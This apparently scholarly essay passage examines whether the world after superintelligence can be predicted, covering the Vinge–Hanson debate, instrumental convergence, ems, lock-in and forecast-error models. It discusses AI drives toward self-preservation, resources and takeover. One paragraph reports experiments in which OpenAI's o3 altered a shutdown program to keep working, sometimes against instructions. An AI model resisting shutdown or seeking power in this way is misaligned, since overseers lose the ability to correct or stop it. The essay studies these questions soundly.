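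Two months earlier, Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, had explained what he thought the goldfish analogy implied. Researchers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and philosophy have developed many concepts for classifying and comparing minds, which people can use to imagine a "zoo" of possible minds, each with its own strengths. If superhuman minds were incomprehensible, these researchers would have missed the most important concepts because humans cannot grasp them. Hanson saw no sign of that, though he admitted to being "seduced" by the apparent generality of human language and computation.

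Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, made the same point with computers. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation another computer can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan suggested that many people can act as such a machine by following rules with pencil and paper. A superhuman mind might then differ from ours only as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory. Its thoughts would be permanently out of our reach only if the gap between us were like that between a wristwatch and a computer, and Sullivan knew of no evidence for such a gap.

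This is the strongest reply to the goldfish comparison, because it identifies something that people have and goldfish lack. But it depends heavily on the condition "given enough time and memory". In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers observes that minds in the same computational class can differ enormously in intelligence, and that nobody has shown that any human is near the top of the class. He was answering a different argument, that ordinary computers could never produce superintelligence, but his observation also counts against Sullivan. For example, an average schoolboy and Einstein could both follow any set of rules, but that ability did not enable the schoolboy to predict general relativity.

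Time matters even more for prediction than for understanding. An ordinary processor performs a billion simple steps in under a second. A clerk doing one step a second by hand would reach the right answer after about 32 years, too late for it to be useful. Similarly, people might in principle understand every decision of a superintelligence but understand each one too late to predict it. Hanson claimed that we could grasp the general nature of better minds, and his argument makes this likely. It gives much less reason to expect that we could anticipate their particular inventions.

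The programmer Hal Finney (1998) challenged the analogy by asking how well simple creatures deal with people. Insects may have no understanding, but their instincts amount to a model of the world, and Finney suggested judging how well this model works when they encounter people. A butterfly flees from large animals, and it is right to flee from people too, since some of them try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done very well by living close to us. Finney concluded that even if we are like ants to superhuman minds, we may be able to predict some simple things about how they will behave.

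His examples show that a creature can anticipate something without understanding it, but they are only partly reassuring. Butterflies treat people as dangerous because of an instinct that natural selection built over a very long time, as insects without it got eaten. The instinct happens to work on people because in this respect they are like other large animals. It did not prepare insects for anything that people did for the first time. When farmers and health officers began spraying DDT in the 1940s, flies died in enormous numbers, and resistant strains spread only afterwards. If people stood in the same relation to a superintelligence, they could expect to predict whatever it had in common with things they already knew, and to be surprised by the rest.

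Bostrom distinguished between imagining a creature's experiences and predicting its behavior, which helps explain why the goldfish comparison is so persuasive. We may be like goldfish in that a world of enhanced minds may contain experiences nobody today can imagine having. But people can often predict what a creature will do without knowing what it is like to be one. A zoologist can say when a colony of bats will leave its cave at dusk, though she has no idea how echolocation feels.

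Analogies alone could not settle the debate. A superhuman mind may differ from ours as ours differs from a goldfish's, or only as a large computer differs from a small one, and nobody has observed one to find out which comparison fits. Yudkowsky told the list that the debate was either about the dynamics of a specific AI, which is a question about real things, or about "battling analogies", which he thought nobody could resolve.

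### Whoever could predict a superintelligence would be one

A different argument for unpredictability makes no comparison with animals. LessWrong gives it in two sentences, and it is easier to examine with the steps set apart:

1. Suppose that you could always predict what a superintelligence would do.
2. Then, whatever problem it faced, you could work out its solution and adopt that solution yourself.
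3. Anyone who can do as well as a superintelligence on every problem is a superintelligence.
4. You are not a superintelligence.
5. Therefore you cannot always predict what a superintelligence would do.

The argument shows at most that you cannot always predict a superhuman mind's decisions, so you would get at least one wrong. The unknowability claim requires that you be unable to predict any of them, or nearly any that matter. The argument's conclusion would hold even if a patient correctly predicted 999 of a superhuman doctor's next thousand prescriptions and got one wrong.

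Defenders of this argument can say that the surprising decisions will be the ones where a superhuman mind outperforms us. A superhuman doctor, for example, is better than human doctors because of the cases where she does what none of them would have thought of. If those cases are the ones that change the world, even a few failures of prediction could spoil a forecast. This is plausible for inventions and strategies, but less plausible for broad results, such as whether her patients live longer.

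Someone might also be able to predict a superintelligence's answers without being clever enough to work them out unaided. If engineers ran a copy of the superintelligence on a problem before the original saw it, they would know the original's answer in advance without having become any cleverer. A defender could fairly reply that the engineers and the copy together are as clever as the original, but then the argument applies only to people working without such help. The method would also work only if the engineers knew exactly what information the original was going to receive, which they seldom would in the outside world.

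The equal-intelligence argument resembles Popper's argument that nobody can know today what people will only find out tomorrow. Both run roughly as follows: to predict something in full detail you must be able to produce it, and you cannot produce it, so you cannot predict it in full detail. Both have the same gap, because neither rules out less detailed predictions, such as Campbell Swinton's outline of television in Popper's case and the patient's expectation of getting better in the case of equal intelligence.

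Popper's argument and the equal-intelligence argument differ in why you cannot produce the thing you are trying to predict. For Popper, you cannot produce it yet. Once someone has made the discovery, other people can learn it, and the same obstacle applies to the next discovery. In the equal-intelligence argument, you lack the ability to produce it, and waiting may not help. The arguments also have different implications for a second superintelligence as good as the first. The equal-intelligence argument does not rule out the second predicting the first, but on Popper's view the two could not predict what they would jointly discover.

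Superintelligence might make the future harder to predict in a new way, because no human expert would be good enough to consult about what it would do. Individual forecasters have always had to deal with people cleverer than they are. A novice chess player cannot guess a grandmaster's moves, but can ask another grandmaster. Similarly, the most capable minds shaping the future have so far been human, so other people of about the same ability could think about what they might do. The lack of such experts would affect detailed predictions far more than coarse ones.

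The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presented the same reasoning as a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). He claimed that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives, even if its final goals are known. He argued that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

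This is an acceptable proof of the modest conclusion if one grants that making the same decisions amounts to having the same intelligence. The argument depends almost entirely on that assumption. Yampolskiy gives no formal definition of intelligence or prediction from which it would follow, so calling the argument a proof adds little to its force. The example of the engineers with their copy is also a problem for him. His title is broader than his result, too. He says that unpredictability in his sense doesn't prevent statistical predictions better than chance, and he observes that the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not say which moves it would choose but could say that it would try to win. Given those concessions, his result is compatible with nearly everything that Hanson, Bostrom and Nielsen believed.

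### Predicting the result without the moves

A weaker chess player may be unable to predict a stronger opponent's moves and still be confident about who will win. Yudkowsky used this example in his 2008 essays to illustrate how we might predict the results of a better mind's actions without predicting the actions themselves, and he later called the weaker player's state "Vingean uncertainty."

Chess organisations rate players by a method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

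E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Between equals, d is 0 and E is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An expected score is not quite the same as a chance of winning. A score of 0.91 could come from 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses in a hundred games.

As the gap in skill between two chess players grows, the result gets easier to predict, but the stronger player's decisive moves generally get harder for the weaker player to guess. Anyone can guess that a player will recapture after losing a queen. But the weaker player would not have found most of the moves that decide the game, because if he could find such moves regularly, his rating would be higher.

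Predicting a stronger player's moves can be much harder than predicting the result of the game. Suppose a player has a 40% chance of guessing each of a stronger opponent's moves, independently of the others. If the opponent makes 40 moves, the player's chance of guessing them all is 0.4^40, or about one in eight quadrillion, but he can still be 99% sure that he will not win. Most of the difficulty of guessing every move comes from the length of the game, and he would do little better against an equal. The opponent's skill mainly affects the result. He could not guess the moves of an opponent who played at random either, but he would expect to win.

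So we can know how things will turn out without being able to foresee what someone will do, and their superior intelligence can make the outcome more predictable. LessWrong applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. If we can predict its goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we have no idea how.

The analogy fails because it assumes we know what the superintelligence is trying to achieve. In chess, the rules state the goal, and everyone can recognise checkmate. Someone who doesn't know a superintelligence's goal is like a spectator who watches a brilliant player without knowing whether she is trying to win, to lose or to arrange the pieces in a pattern. The rules of chess also fix which moves are possible, so a grandmaster cannot win by inventing a new piece. And the formula works because organisers have recorded the results of a very large number of games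 between players of different strengths, whereas nobody has a record of how the world turns out when superintelligences pursue various goals.

### Whether anyone could know the goal

Bostrom thought people could know a superintelligence's goals in advance, or at least narrow them down. He expected the first superintelligences to be either built by people or people who had enhanced themselves, so people should be able to influence their goals. He thought a superintelligence could exist solely to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Unless its makers blundered, a superintelligence would have the values they gave it and enough power to shape the world accordingly. Predicting the result would mainly require working out what values the makers will have.

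The condition about blunders is a large one. In his own comment, Yudkowsky warned that the meaning of a goal may change after people impose it on a machine. An instruction to "serve humans" would not protect people if the machine came to count robots as humans. At that time he also believed that a superintelligence without imposed goals would work out for itself what was truly good, so its makers' wishes would be a poor guide to what it would do. Bostrom rejected the idea that a mind "revolts" and adopts a worthier purpose once it is clever enough. He regarded this as at most a fact about human psychology. The two men therefore made opposite predictions about what a superintelligence would aim for, which one would need to know to apply the lesson from chess.

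Even if we correctly guessed a superintelligence's values, we might not be able to predict much about the world it would create. Bostrom conceded that it could be very hard to work out which physical arrangement best serves a given value. Unlike a chess player, who knows what a won position looks like, a forecaster who knew only that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible would not know what it would build.

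Hanson relied more on competition than on values. His paper derived mathematical predictions about one aspect of behaviour after the singularity, and he offered it to sceptics on the list as evidence that analysis was possible. Clemmensen (1998) enjoyed the paper but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about a superintelligence's structure and motives. Bostrom also expected economic reasoning to predict some of what independent, competing agents would do, but suspected there might not be several such agents. Yudkowsky asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one distinguishable agent. If there were not, the usual reasoning about rivals and markets would not apply.

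Clemmensen's objection is fair, but every forecast needs assumptions, and stating them openly is useful. A prediction such as "if several superintelligences compete for limited resources, then they will behave like this" can be well founded even when nobody knows whether they will compete. Popper allowed economists to make the same sort of conditional prediction. People could then argue about the condition separately, and perhaps watch for signs of it as the technology develops.

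### What Vinge gave up, and what he kept

Vinge began his replies by stating what he was committed to. He thought that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said this mild claim was still very credible. Hanson had argued that minds with human powers of thought could understand higher ones, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this.

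His intuition still favoured the strong claim, though he acknowledged that some of his reasons assumed that superhuman minds would resemble distributed computer systems, whose parts can merge, split and change size. If minds did that, it would not even be clear how many there were to predict. But over the previous five or ten years he had found a view more like Hanson's increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being. It would have extraordinarily good intuition because it would draw on an enormous amount of unconscious work, as we already do on a smaller scale.

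Vinge found such a creature fairly easy to imagine, and he was probably right, but that doesn't mean people could predict it. They might understand how a human-like decision-maker weighs the suggestions that reach her and still have no way of telling what those suggestions will be. Hanson's argument and Vinge's concession were largely about understanding, so prediction can remain difficult even if the two men agree.

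Hanson and Vinge came close to agreeing. On 7 September Hanson told the list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", and he granted that there might be styles of thinking radically different from ours. He now saw timing as the central issue. He believed most thoughtful people would accept that if our descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years, superhuman machines may well appear and their world may be very hard to picture. Vinge's radical claim was that all this would happen within a few decades, with the strangest part taking only a few years.

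This comparison does not settle whether a singularity differs only in degree, by bringing the usual strangeness of the distant future sooner. A future a billion years away is hard to picture partly because it may contain superhuman minds, and the dispute is over whether such minds bring a new kind of uncertainty. Hanson showed that the uncertainty need not be specific to a sudden singularity, but not that it has the same causes as Keynes's uncertainty in 1937 about the world of 1970.

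Hanson also doubted Vinge's argument that progress would accelerate because machines would run "what if" trials faster than brains do. He argued that economic growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of the human brain, and that computers had become vastly faster in the last century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computing power might make little difference until there was enough of it, and that machines could also run bigger and more detailed trials than a brain can. On 16 September Hanson gave up trying to keep the discussion to a single claim. "O.K. Uncle", he wrote in the messages by Finney and colleagues. As far as he could now tell, Vinge used "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

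A few contributors thought the whole problem depended on how intelligent the observer is. Michael Lorrey argued on the list that a singularity is like a horizon. As people's intelligence grows, they can see further, so they never reach the point at which the future becomes incomprehensible. The roboticist Hans Moravec had said much the same to Vinge in 1982. Vinge recalled in the interview with Orban that Moravec meant to "ride that curve" and expected the journey to be smooth and quite clear. Vinge conceded that his own claim might be a "moot point" if people became smarter along the way.

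This would be good news for Moravec, but it doesn't help a forecaster in 1982, who has to predict the later world with the mind he has, even if he may one day have a better one. Vinge had another reason for preferring "singularity" to "horizon". The human mind had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological changes, but he thought this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He compared it to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. It would be odd to describe childhood as something that gradually came into the embryo's view, even though one could say that the embryo has merely been enhanced.

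Vinge still held this position in 2008, when he told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of "not being able to see beyond" than most people were. Ten years earlier, he had given up only the wording and any pretence of a proof. Hanson had allowed in his original comment that understanding the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that we could not develop those concepts ourselves or have them explained to us. If Hanson is right, people before a singularity lack ideas, as people did before the discovery of quantum mechanics. The difficulty would be new if Vinge is right, because then no amount of teaching would be enough.

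## Predictions made about the world after superintelligence

People have made predictions about the world after superintelligence for decades. If the unknowability claim is true, none of these predictions can be well founded, so one way to test the claim is to examine the reasons behind the best of them. Those reasons have to hold however clever the superintelligence turns out to be. Some writers look for such reasons in physics and mathematics, and others in the needs that almost any agent has, in economic competition, or in the values of the people who build the first superintelligence.

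### What no mind could do

Nielsen's 1998 list of limits on any superintelligence covered faster-than-light signals, quantum copying and Succinct Circuit Value. It also included Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and a theorem that no algorithm can sort every topological space (roughly, a shape that can be stretched but not torn) into its type. These predictions don't depend on a superintelligence's goals or how it thinks. A proof that no program can do a task also applies to any program that a superintelligence might write.

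The physical limits also hold only if the known laws are right. Vinge did not expect superhuman minds to compute effectively with infinite numbers, but he added that such things no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him. His reservation is fair, because physicists have revised their laws before. But relativity has passed a century of tests, and an engineer's intelligence, however great, is no evidence that relativity will fail future ones.

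Some of these limits can be expressed as numbers. Nothing a superintelligence does on Earth can affect the nearest star beyond the sun for at least 4.2 years, or the Andromeda galaxy for about 2.5 million. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine using the sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts could erase at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. A colder machine could erase more bits with the same energy. The limit also applies only to erasing bits, and in principle a machine could compute while erasing very few.

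When a prediction depends on something being impossible, its weakest step is usually the assumption that nobody could reach the same goal another way. Some secure communication systems rely on the fact that quantum states cannot be copied perfectly, so an eavesdropper who tried to copy the key would disturb it. A superintelligence could not copy the key perfectly either, but it might find a fault in the equipment or bribe someone with access to the key. Proofs that a problem is hard leave a similar gap, because they normally concern the worst cases, and other cases may be solvable. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding the shortest route through any given set of points, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through one set of 85,900.

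Predictions based on physical limits, such as the speed of light, are the most secure ones available, but those limits don't help predict whether governments or people will still exist.

### What almost any goal would require

A weaker chess player can be confident about the result of a game only because he knows his opponent is trying to win, and a forecaster may not know what a superintelligence is trying to do. The theory of instrumental convergence is an attempt to make predictions without that knowledge, by identifying means that would be useful for nearly any goal.

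Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to make their goals precise. They will also tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, according to Omohundro, who allowed that some exceptional systems will want to change their goals. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom later gave the theory its best-known form. The argument runs roughly as follows:

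1. A superintelligence will have some final goal and will be good at pursuing it.
2. For a wide range of goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and has more resources.
3. An agent that is good at pursuing its goal will seek whatever makes success more likely.
4. Therefore a superintelligence will probably seek survival, a stable goal, greater capability and resources, whatever its final goal is.

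Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It will calculate fewer if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, and more if it has more energy and computers. Bostrom combined this reasoning with his orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Because people might try to stop such a machine, and their bodies contain matter it could use, he suggested that the default result of building a superintelligence may be an existential catastrophe.

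The third step is the doubtful one. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, likewise separates the claim that something would be useful from the claim that agents will pursue it. The drawbacks of pursuing something useful can outweigh the benefits for a machine too. For example, if a superintelligence wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources will delay the milk.

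To test the theory, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He represents these desires by a function D that gives each possible world W a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia. If Sia is rational, it chooses the act A with the highest expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) · D(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability that Sia gives to world W on the supposition that it does A. Gallow then draws D at random. Every world gets the same score on average, scores above and below that average are equally likely, and the score of one world carries no information about the score of another.

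Under these assumptions, Sia is just as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, whatever the two acts are, even if A is "seize the power station" and B is "leave it alone". In a choice among n acts with distinct outcomes, each act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, so with three acts each has at least a 25% chance.

But the chances need not be equal when there are three or more acts. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of A has standard deviation σ√(Σ P_A(W)²). This is σ for an act with one certain outcome and σ/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. A single random score is more often extreme than an average of four, so the act with the certain outcome is more likely to be the best (and also the worst). Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

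Gallow found two further biases in sequences of decisions. The first is that Sia tends to keep its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and choose between outcomes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It compares the better of the two worlds it could choose with its present desires to the single world that would follow from changing them. If the scores of all three worlds come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, so Sia keeps its desires two times out of three. The second bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia can take the first of ten prizes now or wait and choose among the other nine, it will wait nine times out of ten.

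He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The option that leads to more choices later isn't always the one that favours survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, a Sia with random desires will probably play. He concludes that the biases he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

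This is a strong objection to the claim that the drives follow from rationality alone, but it relies on a strange set of desires. Under Gallow's random draw, an agent that loves a world with a thousand paperclips is no more likely to love one with a thousand and one. The goals people usually worry about, such as digits of π, profit or pleasure, are for more of some quantity, and more resources generally help with those. Gallow adopts the random draw because it seems a natural reading of Bostrom's argument, and he concedes that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task. A defender can therefore restrict the theory to agents with open-ended goals, but must then predict that people will build such agents, even though the theory was supposed to make predictions possible without knowing anything about the goals.

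Some defenders reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that it would hardly notice any drawback. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what Sia wants. It does, but the assumption is fairly modest. If a machine can gain a great deal of computing power with a second's work, only an unusual goal would make that work not worth doing.

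Philosophers have also challenged the claim that an agent would try to keep the same goal, which Gallow thought the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent is not irrational simply because it gives up its goal. Roughly, it can take all the necessary means while it has the goal, and it has no reason to take them once the goal is gone. This seems less convincing for an agent that can see the change coming. A machine that wants more digits of π in the year 3000 has a reason today to prevent a change tomorrow that would mean fewer of them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the argument for danger needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts he considers do not support its conclusion.

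Even if a superintelligence seeks power, it may not seek all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states want power but do not usually destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in other states. Nielsen made a related point in 1998, that humans and bacteria can each claim to be the dominant species on earth because they dominate different niches. In reply, Vinge suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, though he warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck where people live.

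Researchers can look for these drives in present AI systems. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's model o3 often altered the shutdown program to keep working, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with instructions that clearly gave the shutdown priority over the problems, and the models complied. The first result fits Omohundro's prediction, but it could also have come from conflicting instructions, and the second result makes that explanation more likely. Neither experiment can show what a system would do if it were clever enough to find better ways to avoid shutdown than editing a file.

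In 1998, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would send out a wave of colonisation in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If so, any older superintelligence elsewhere might be visible to us or might already have arrived. Bostrom disagreed with Vinge's earlier suggestion that we see no sign of other civilisations because they are too strange for anyone to interact with. Vinge replied that self-destruction would explain the lack of signs better than the singularity does. This lack is some evidence against the idea that superintelligences are common and always expand, but we can't tell from it which part of the idea is wrong. Bostrom's prediction also requires the superintelligence to have a goal that more space would serve, which a machine built to run one city's water supply might not have.

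### Competition among copied minds

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) contains probably the most detailed forecast of a world run by minds other than ordinary human ones. An "em", short for emulation, is a model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan and run on a computer. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before other machines can do most human jobs, that nobody at first understands them well enough to redesign them much, and that they compete in fairly free markets. He then applies standard economics and other established social science to this scenario.

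The main step in Hanson's argument is that copying ems drives down wages. If an em costs one dollar an hour to run and can earn twenty, its owner or the em itself can profit by making a copy. Copying continues until competition for work brings the wage down to little more than the cost of running an em. Nearly all the copies would be of the most productive people, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand humans. He expects a typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a human and the economy to double every month or so. The era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as a thousand years or more.

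The weakest premise of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* is that emulated human brains, or "ems", will arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. By 2026 companies had built very capable AI systems by training them on data, while nobody was close to emulating a human brain. Even if the rest of the book is sound, it could describe a world that never exists. Its reasoning about wages would still apply to machines and anyone competing with them, because it requires only that workers be cheap to copy. But many of Hanson's details about how ems live depend on their being human.

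The forecast can be this detailed because ems are what Vinge called weak superhumanity, minds like ours that run faster. Hanson says much less about the minds that might replace them. People who accept his premises can still disagree about ems. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, objected that owners would choose the most docile people to copy, so ems would be more like slaves than workers in a free market. Economic theory implies that owners will select for profitable traits, but it doesn't settle whether those will include initiative or obedience.

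Selection could also work on minds nothing like ours. Suppose two groups of superintelligences start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends a little on art and grows by 2%. After a thousand years the first group will have about 17,000 times as much as the second. A forecaster who didn't know the original mix of goals could still predict that those most favourable to growth would prevail. The prediction fails if the groups agree to limit competition, if resources run out early, or if one group takes control at the start.

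### Tracks laid by the founders

In 1998 Bostrom developed his idea that the makers' values would decide the outcome into the "track hypothesis", which doesn't rely on competition between agents. Under this hypothesis, each value defines an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events are on the track to an attractor, they will continue until they reach it.

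A forecaster would list the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when someone creates the first superintelligence. Bostrom hoped that the list would be fairly short. If it contained only pleasure, obedience to a religion and the glory of one nation, for example, the forecaster would assign a probability to each of three possible futures.

The hypothesis requires that the makers avoid a serious mistake and that their values are something a machine can maximise. Most people want several things at once, want each one less as they get more of it, and have never decided how to trade one against another. A committee of such people might ask a superintelligence to protect everyone's rights and otherwise leave people alone. The world could then keep changing in ways the committee never chose, rather than moving toward a fixed outcome.

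Whether Hanson's forecast or Bostrom's hypothesis applies depends on how evenly power is spread when superintelligence arrives. If many agents compete, those that sacrifice growth for the founders' values may lose ground. If one agent controls everything, it has no rivals to push it towards growth.

### Whether superintelligence could make the far future easier to predict

Superintelligence might make parts of the far future more predictable than they have ever been. Societies change partly because rulers die, their successors have different ideas, and officials reinterpret founding documents. A superintelligence might remove many such causes and so bring about lock-in, a state in which some feature of society, such as its ruling values, is fixed for a very long time.

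In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do practically all the mental work that people can. They argue that AGI would let people preserve a detailed specification of their values without losing any information, and build AGI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They also argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, no outside threat would be likely to remove it.

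Digital copying explains much of the first claim. Suppose a machine stores each bit in three places, and each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If the machine uses the majority value, it will be wrong only about three times in a million, and it can repair the bad copy and repeat the check as often as needed. An institution could store whole minds this way, as well as documents. Judges who disagree about an old constitution's meaning cannot ask the people who wrote it, but an AGI institution might be able to consult a preserved mind that knew what the founders intended.

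How long a state of the world lasts depends on how often events happen that would end it. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) uses a similar rate to examine longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. He asks how long an attempt to put the world into a good state will keep making a difference. He counts both events that would destroy the state and events that would have produced it anyway, since either kind cancels the difference. To predict only whether a state will survive, we need to count just the first kind.

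If such events happen at a constant average rate r per year, the chance that none happens in t years is

S(t) = e^(−rt).

At 1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is e^(−10), or about 0.00005. Cutting the rate a hundredfold, to 0.01% a year, raises that chance to e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. The middle row of the table uses a rate that Tarsney derived from a 2003 estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity an even chance of surviving the next century.

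| Yearly rate | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 0.69% | 0.50 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Some states of the world are already very unlikely to be disrupted. Tarsney notes that someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be reasonably confident it will still be there in a million years. That fact about the future is unimportant, but the case for lock-in is that superintelligence could make values or institutions almost as durable as the object.

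If an institution survives n years without failing, an observer can be 95% confident only that its yearly failure rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate as low as 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 years, or a thousand years of observing thirty similar institutions. So anyone who expects lock-in has to rely on an argument about engineering, and that argument is weakest where failures are not independent. Three copies of a document, or a million loyal machines, give no protection against a flaw they all share. If Popper's proof is sound, the institution also could not foresee all its own discoveries, and one of them might reveal a way for it to fail.

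However, long survival can still be fairly likely when the rate is uncertain. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 0.45, almost entirely because the rate might be low. A state that lasted that long would almost certainly have the low rate, so an observer at that point should expect it to last much longer.

A forecaster can know that a state will last without knowing which state it will be. Suppose that one of ten sets of values will become locked in, that all ten seem equally likely today, and that the winning set will have a 0.01% chance of being replaced each year. Someone who predicts today which values will rule 1,000 years after lock-in has about a 9% chance of being right, compared with about 90% for someone who predicts it the day after lock-in. Today's forecaster is limited almost entirely by not knowing which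 set will win, and would still have only about a 10% chance of being right about the values ruling 100 years after lock-in.

Forecasts ordinarily get steadily worse as they reach further ahead. With lock-in, they would get much worse when the values are chosen and then hardly worsen for centuries. This would be a difference in kind, but not the one Vinge had in mind. It would apply only to whatever was locked in, so a world whose ruling values never changed could still have unpredictable art or science, and perhaps unpredictable wars if the values permitted them.

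### How much weight these predictions can bear

Nobody has tested any of these predictions on a superintelligence, because none exists. The physical limits deserve the most trust because physicists have tested them on other systems. The prediction that a superintelligence will seek resources is more informative than those limits, but it depends on the kind of goal the machine has. Forecasts of wages, tracks and lock-in depend on further conditions, and the probability that all of them hold might be quite small.

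People may be able to check some of the conditions before superintelligence arrives. Engineers can find out whether their systems have the goals they intended, and anyone can see whether one developer is far ahead or several are level. Those observations would help a forecaster choose between Hanson's competitive world and Bostrom's tracks, but not predict what life in either would be like.

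## Mathematical models of how forecasts lose accuracy

Let E(t) be the typical error of a forecast that looks t years ahead. If a singularity only made everything happen c times faster, the typical error would become E(ct), which would be more of the same kind of uncertainty. A typical error larger than E(ct) would need another cause.

### Chaos

A chaotic system obeys fixed laws, but two starting points that are almost identical soon lead to very different results. If a forecaster's measurement of the starting point is off by δ₀, the error after time t is roughly δ₀e^(λt), where λ measures how quickly neighbouring paths separate. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. That happens at

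T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Better instruments extend the horizon only a little, because it grows with the logarithm of their precision. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon, however long it already was. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the orbits of the inner planets grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) about every five million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the earth's position grows to the distance between the earth and the sun in about 115 million years. Measuring the position to 1.5 centimetres would add only about 35 million years.

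MacIntyre's remark that trivial accidents can have large effects describes chaotic systems, and it applies to ordinary futures as much as to strange ones. A superintelligence could measure the world far more finely than people can and still extend the forecast horizon by only a few multiples of 1/λ. If events moved c times faster, λ would become cλ and the horizon would shrink to T/c, so chaos accounts for only a difference of degree between ordinary and strange futures.

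Nobody has measured λ for human history, so the formula can't tell us when forecasts about it become unreliable. The formula also applies more to details than to averages. A meteorologist can predict that next July in Paris will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on a particular July day.

### Random shocks to a trend

Technology costs are a better test because people have kept records of them. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent because each year's cost starts from the previous year's.

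A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes can average them to estimate μ, and then extend the trend. Two things will make her wrong:

1. New shocks arrive. Over τ years their variances add up to K²τ.
2. Her estimate of μ is slightly off, with variance K²/m. She repeats this mistake in every year of the forecast, so it contributes K²τ²/m.

The variance of the error in the logarithm is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m).

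At short horizons, new shocks cause most of the forecast error. The misjudged trend causes as much error as the shocks when the forecaster looks as far ahead as she has looked back (τ = m), and more beyond that.

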